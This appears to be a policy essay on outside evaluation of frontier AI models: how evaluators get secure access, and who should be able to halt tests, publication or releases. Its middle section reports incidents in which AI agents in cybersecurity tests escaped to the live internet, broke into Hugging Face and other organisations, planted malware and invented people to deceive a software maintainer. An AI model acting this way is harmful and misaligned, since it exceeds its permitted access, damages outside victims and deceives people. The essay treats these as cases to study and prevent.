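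Working on the developer's computers makes it harder for an evaluator to take things away, but it puts her own secrets at risk. If the company can see her test questions, it could train the next model to answer them, which would make the test worthless. The European Commission can require a developer to switch off its logging, which addresses this problem, but a private evaluator would have to negotiate for that. On-site visits also take up the company's staff time, because employees have to prepare the systems and supervise visitors.

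Evaluators can avoid some of these drawbacks by working remotely through an interface that runs their experiments on the developer's servers and returns the results. They could fine-tune a model or measure its activations without holding the weights. Apollo also wants developers that can suppress a model's test awareness to give evaluators a setting that does so. Heron's evaluator could then have run her last experiment from her own office.

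The main drawback is that the evaluator can run only the experiments that the interface allows. If she sees something strange in the activations and the interface returns only averages, she can't investigate it. She also has to trust that the developer has connected her to the right model. Occasional visits to repeat a few tests on site would help with both problems.

A secure enclave could let an outside evaluator test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. It is a sealed computing environment that runs an agreed program on the model and the evaluator's questions and releases only the agreed result. But Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves need all parties online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before they can handle very large computations reliably. For now, enclaves are probably more useful for short, fixed tests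 than for weeks of open-ended investigation.

A cheaper method is to have outsiders review the company's own tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Reviewers can notice that a company forgot to run a test, but they can't find out what the result would have been.

### Keeping methods from reaching a rival

None of these methods can make an evaluator forget what she has learned, so developers also want limits on where she works next. A cooling-off period would stop her from joining or evaluating a competitor for some months. Because the leading American companies are so closely matched, much of what she knows might be out of date after six months.

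That would be a lot to ask of people who are already scarce, unless someone paid them while they waited. It may also be hard to enforce, because California, where METR and the leading developers have offices, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking another job. A strict rule for evaluators alone would also do little for secrecy, since the developers' own engineers can move to a rival with far more knowledge than a visiting evaluator is likely to pick up.

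A ban on serving two developers at once could apply to individuals or to organisations. METR's risk report from early 2026 drew on raw reasoning and private information from four rival companies, and by late November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo says it has worked with all the frontier developers. If the ban applied to organisations, nobody outside government could use inside access to compare the companies, and a weakness they all shared would be easier to miss.

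A rule for individuals would have much smaller drawbacks, provided the organisation kept its teams apart. METR already does some of this. It said in February that it gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the researchers testing that model see its outputs (METR, 2026). New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that even saying they have no access to a model can give something away. It also warns them about betting on prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge. A few senior people could still compare the teams' conclusions without seeing how each company trains its models.

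Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. According to NDTV, evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the two higher tiers see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Giving more access to evaluators who have proved reliable makes sense, but the publishing rules are backwards as protection for secrets, because only the evaluators who see the least, and so have the least to leak, need approval to publish.

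Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on common security standards and common terms for levels of access. The standards could include a security check before access begins, records of each session, passwords that expire and a duty to destroy data afterwards. An evaluator could then meet one standard instead of negotiating separate rules with every company. This would particularly help small organisations, which may know a lot about biology or accents but have no security department.

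Developers and evaluators could share a secure building, so that small evaluators would not each need to pay for their own. But a building that held copies of several companies' weights would be a very attractive target for thieves. A safer design would leave the weights on each developer's servers and use the building only for secure connections to them. Evaluators could bring their own tests and talk to one another without an employee of the developer in the room.

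## Who should be able to stop an evaluation or a release

Secure access protects a model from its testers, but tests can also endanger outsiders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests reached the live internet in three separate cases and acted against people and organisations unconnected to the tests. The Brazilian patient's hospital could have been one of those organisations. The power to stop an evaluation can therefore protect outsiders, but a developer could also use it to avoid a test it expects its model to fail.

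### Tests that reached outsiders

The attack on Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI ran on its own models to measure their hacking skills. OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July, the models gained control of part of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories while looking for help with their tasks. They also misused the accounts or software of at least two customers of other online services. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

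OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. A month later, its on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

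OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Across six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and Irregular had both wrongly believed that Irregular's test environment had no internet connection. In the most serious case, the model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident was in April. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

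UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its test, which it ran 122 times on seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond what the test allowed, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm but admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

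| Test | Who was harmed | Who could have stopped it | Who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | Hugging Face and customers of other services | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI, after the attack; Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | Three organisations | Anthropic or Irregular, if either had watched the runs live | Nobody at the time, though one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real |
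| UK AISI's test | Nobody, as far as is known | UK AISI | UK AISI, within about an hour of an alert |

The victims could not have stopped any of these tests, because they did not know about them. Requiring approval in advance might not have helped much either. Anthropic and Irregular believed their tests were sealed off from the internet, and would have told an approval committee so. Anthropic also says its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A committee might have done better with UK AISI's test, since it could have asked why the agents needed open internet access. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify that access each time.

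### Anthropic's halt

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. That did not stop UK AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved between 25 and 28 July. Neither organisation's announcement mentions either one warning the other. When a model misbehaves in one test, everyone running a similar test on it needs to know within hours.

Anthropic's own tests resumed after a short pause, and by 31 August it had allowed outside partners to resume theirs. Reuters reports that the outside tests stopped for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

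- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone checks this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close supervision, so that the testers can find its weak points.
- The testers confirm that the task is possible, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to succeed.
- The instructions tell the model what it must not do, instead of merely telling it that it has no internet access.
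- A monitor follows the run live and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

These conditions seem sensible, and Anthropic follows them too. But Anthropic decided alone when outsiders had to stop and when they could start again. There is little reason to suspect it wanted to escape scrutiny, because it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Another developer, though, might use an incident as an excuse to keep evaluators out while it prepared a release. A rule could prevent this by forbidding a developer to release a model while it is blocking outside tests of it.

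### When anyone can start and when anyone can stop

One response to these incidents would be to give more people the power to stop a test. Whether that helps depends on what happens when they disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act without the others' consent. If an act is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but it will still happen if one person overestimates its benefits enough to go ahead. In 1859, many landowners could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants became a major pest.

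Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the name comes from the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose a test has a true value of −1, so it does more harm than good. Each party estimates its value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The test will look good to a party whose error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.16. If N parties judge independently and any of them can run the test, the probability that someone does is

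1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

A single party runs the harmful test 16 percent of the time. With five parties, at least one runs it 58 percent of the time, even though none is selfish or unusually careless.

Vetoes create the opposite problem, because one mistaken party can block a useful test. Suppose a test has a true value of +1, so that each party has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any of five parties can veto it, at least one will do so 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but he has to stay because one giantess refuses.

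The table compares four rules for five parties.

| Rule | Harmful test goes ahead | Useful test does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five may run it | 58% | 0.01% |
| One named party decides | 16% | 16% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Any of the five may veto it | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority makes few mistakes of either kind because at least three of the five parties would have to misjudge the test in the same way. But this only works if their errors are independent. If all five rely on the same wrong description of the test, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote will be little better than one party's opinion. Anthropic and Irregular shared a false belief about the internet connection, so asking both would not have helped.

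The rule with the fewest mistakes is also not always the best, because some mistakes are much worse than others. If harmful and useful tests are equally common, giving each of the five parties a veto is better than a majority vote only if running a harmful test is more than about 17 times as damaging as losing a useful one. That seems unlikely for most tests, but it may be true of releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

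People can also reduce the unilateralist's curse by being more cautious when they know that others could act. In one version of the model, each of four possible actors should go ahead only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in estimating it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse doesn't apply to every kind of agent. An evaluator considering a risky test could ask herself why three other teams with the same model have decided against it.

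### The cost of several vetoes

Those calculations assume that everyone means well. A party with a veto might instead ask for something in return for not using it, as Infirm did with Able. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, argues that a resource tends to be underused when too many owners can each exclude others from it. His main example is Moscow in the 1990s, where many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from street kiosks, because anyone who wanted to use a shop needed permission from several bodies.

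Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, turn this into a model. They imagine a car park where every driver needs a green ticket from one seller and a red ticket from another. The same reasoning can apply to tests of Heron. Let Q be the number of tests that evaluators run in a year and p the total price of permission for each one. The price might be money, or a concession such as a narrower scope. Evaluators run fewer tests as the price rises:

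p = a − bQ

Each of n veto-holders sets a price without consulting the rest and tries to earn as much as possible. A veto-holder's best price turns out to be half of what remains of a after subtracting the prices of the others. If all of them charge the same, each charges a/(n + 1), and the number of tests is

Q = a / (b(n + 1))

Suppose a is $12,000 and b is $200, so evaluators would run 60 tests a year if permission were free.

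| Veto-holders | Price each one charges | Total price of a test | Tests per year | Veto-holders' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 30 | $180,000 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $8,000 | 20 | $160,000 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | 10 | $100,000 |

With five veto-holders, evaluators run a third as many tests as with one, and the veto-holders earn less in total. This happens because a veto-holder that raises its price for permission bears only part of the loss from the tests that no longer happen. They would all earn more if they agreed on a single lower price, but Buchanan and Yoon assume they cannot.

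The car park model fits evaluations badly. Free parking would cause congestion, so the car park yields the most value when a single owner charges for entry. Tests of an AI model hardly interfere with one another, so even the first veto-holder causes a loss by halving the number of tests. In the car park model, veto-holders also want payment. A developer that fears a bad result may want no test at all, whatever the evaluator offers. A regulator may not want anything for itself, and the law may let it refuse only for good reasons. Buchanan and Yoon make similar points about officials who issue permits. They also accept that such officials have prevented some harmful projects, a benefit their model leaves out.

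It is still useful as a warning about adding vetoes one at a time. In September 2026, UK AISI could test the latest version of Mythos only if Anthropic agreed and the US government did not object. If the people affected by AI also gained a veto, the three parties would together block about 41 percent of useful tests at the error rate used above, even if all of them meant well.

### Four ways to design a stop

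At least four designs could let outsiders stop a dangerous test or release without blocking too many good ones.

- One named body holds the veto. Everyone knows who is responsible, and nobody else can hold things up.
- A majority of several parties can stop it. One bad judgment is then not enough to decide the matter.
- A veto lapses after a deadline. The holder can delay something but cannot block it by doing nothing.
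- Whoever stops it must give reasons in public. This makes it harder to stop something for a bad reason.

A law could combine these, for example by letting a regulator stop a release for 60 days and requiring it to publish its reasons. The best combination depends on how quickly harm could occur and whether a wrong decision is reversible.

### Stopping a test

Agents can do damage within hours, so someone has to be able to halt a running test immediately. A named person on duty with access to the logs can do this fastest. The main argument against relying on one person is the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June.

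OpenAI's staff are now supposed to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate with hindsight. The people who decide whether to pause still work for OpenAI.

A majority vote is too slow for an emergency, because someone who can already see the problem might have to wake the other voters at night before stopping it. A vote works better before a test begins, when the developer, the evaluator and an independent security engineer could vote on whether the test needs internet access. The engineer should inspect the test environment personally, because otherwise all three may be relying on the same mistaken description.

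If pauses expire automatically, several parties can stop a test without each having a permanent veto. Suppose each of five parties can pause a test of Heron once, for two days. If each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly pausing a useful test, the chance that at least one does so is still 58 percent. But the test still takes place, and the average delay is only 1.6 days even if the pauses never overlap. The danger is that a harmful test might resume before anyone understands what went wrong, so a regulator should be able to extend the pause.

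A developer could also pause a test to use up the evaluator's time. SecureBio had four days with Astra, so a two-day pause would have taken half of them. The rules should therefore give the evaluator back any days lost to a pause.

Developers who had to give public reasons for stopping a test would be less likely to stop one merely because the results were embarrassing. But describing a security flaw before it is fixed could help attackers, and an engineer who expected to defend her decision in public might hesitate too long. It would be better to let her stop the test without explanation and require reasons later from whoever decides to extend the pause. Anthropic gave its reasons a week after it stopped its tests, which seems soon enough.

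None of this helps a victim who has noticed an attack but does not know where it comes from. Developers could share an emergency contact, and each could promise to check or pause its running tests whenever an organisation reported an attack by AI agents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended, so the contact would not have prevented the attack. But it might have led OpenAI to stop its tests before 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

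### Stopping publication

The unilateralist's curse is a concern here because nobody can take back a published finding. If five teams discover how to get instructions for a dangerous virus out of Heron, the team that worries least may publish the method. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, an American magazine that worked out and published how a hydrogen bomb functions. Its staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

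Bostrom and colleagues also admit that acting alone has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against their argument. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that more people might have supported Ellsberg if the public had had a vote.

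A power to stop publication of an evaluation should cover dangerous details, such as the method for getting virus instructions out of Heron, which resembles the mechanism of the bomb. It should not cover embarrassing findings, such as evidence that Heron's maker ignored a warning, which resembles the Pentagon Papers.

If one named body holds the power to stop an evaluation or a release, it should be a neutral referee, not the developer. The referee would need enough expertise to recognise a trade secret or a dangerous detail. Scientific journals already do something similar. After two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on them.

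A majority vote suits a factual question, such as whether a paragraph would help someone make a virus, because several biologists can judge it separately. It is a bad way to decide whether a finding is fair, because established evaluators could outvote a newcomer who had found something they had all missed. Giving every company in a joint report a veto would be worse, since with five companies the report might never be published. Each company should have a say only over its own secrets.

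A disclosure deadline such as Google's 90 days works well for flaws that a developer can repair. But instructions for making a virus are just as dangerous after 90 days, so the referee would need the power to withhold such details indefinitely.

Victims of a test may also deserve a short delay before publication so that they can secure their systems. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts in July to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and UK AISI told GitHub, the website where its agent had been active, before it published. But the developer should not be able to use the victims' interests to delay publication for months to protect its own reputation.

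Public reasons are probably most useful here, because they are so easy to give. Evaluators can state in a report that they left something out, what kind of information it is and who asked for its removal, as Apollo Research and Transluce can now partly do. In rare cases, even this might show an attacker where to look, and the referee could then allow a vaguer notice.

### Stopping a release

When each developer decides for itself whether to release a model, a single developer's misjudgment can lead to a harmful release. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. Several closely matched companies may soon be able to release models with the same dangerous ability. If five developers made independent judgments with the error rate used above, at least one would release a harmful model 58 percent of the time. Competition would probably make a harmful release more likely.

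A regulator that can veto any release would reduce this risk. The developer can always decide not to release its own model, so a harmful release would require both to make a mistake. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is about 3 percent for each model, but at least one of them would hold back a useful model about 29 percent of the time. A third veto would lower the chance of a harmful release to 0.4 percent but raise the chance of holding back a useful model to 41 percent. A third veto might be worthwhile for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but hardly for one that sorts emergency calls.

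A regulator can also hurt people by stopping a release by mistake. A model that might help someone attack a hospital could also help the hospital find and repair its own weaknesses. After the Commerce Department in effect took Mythos and Fable off the market in June, dozens of security leaders warned that the government might be weakening American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

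A panel that decided by majority would make fewer mistakes than one official, provided its members did not all rely on the same evaluation. The panel could commission two evaluations from teams that do not see each other's work until both have finished. However, a panel is slower, and its members can blame one another for a bad decision.

Choosing the panel's members would also be hard. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. A panel of frontier developers would have this bias, since a company that considered such models too dangerous to build would have no seat. The vote might also need to include people affected by the decision, so the Brazilian patient would have a representative but not a veto.

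A deadline for the veto would stop a regulator from blocking a model through delay, which matters when a few months can make it obsolete. But if the veto lapses, an untested model goes on sale. A developer could cause this by answering questions slowly or giving evaluators too little access. The period should therefore begin only when the evaluators have everything they are entitled to, and it should pause whenever the developer halts a test. The regulator might also need one extension for a model whose results are unclear.

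A veto would be harder to abuse if the regulator had to publish its reasons. This matters more when the veto blocks a release than when it blocks a test, because more money is at stake. Some of the evidence may be classified or useful to attackers. The regulator could then publish a summary and show the rest to a judge if the developer sued.

For most models, the best of these arrangements seems to be a single regulator that must decide by a deadline and publish its reasons. The developer would still have a good deal of influence over the timing. If Heron's maker provides its training records three weeks late, the decision will come three weeks later.
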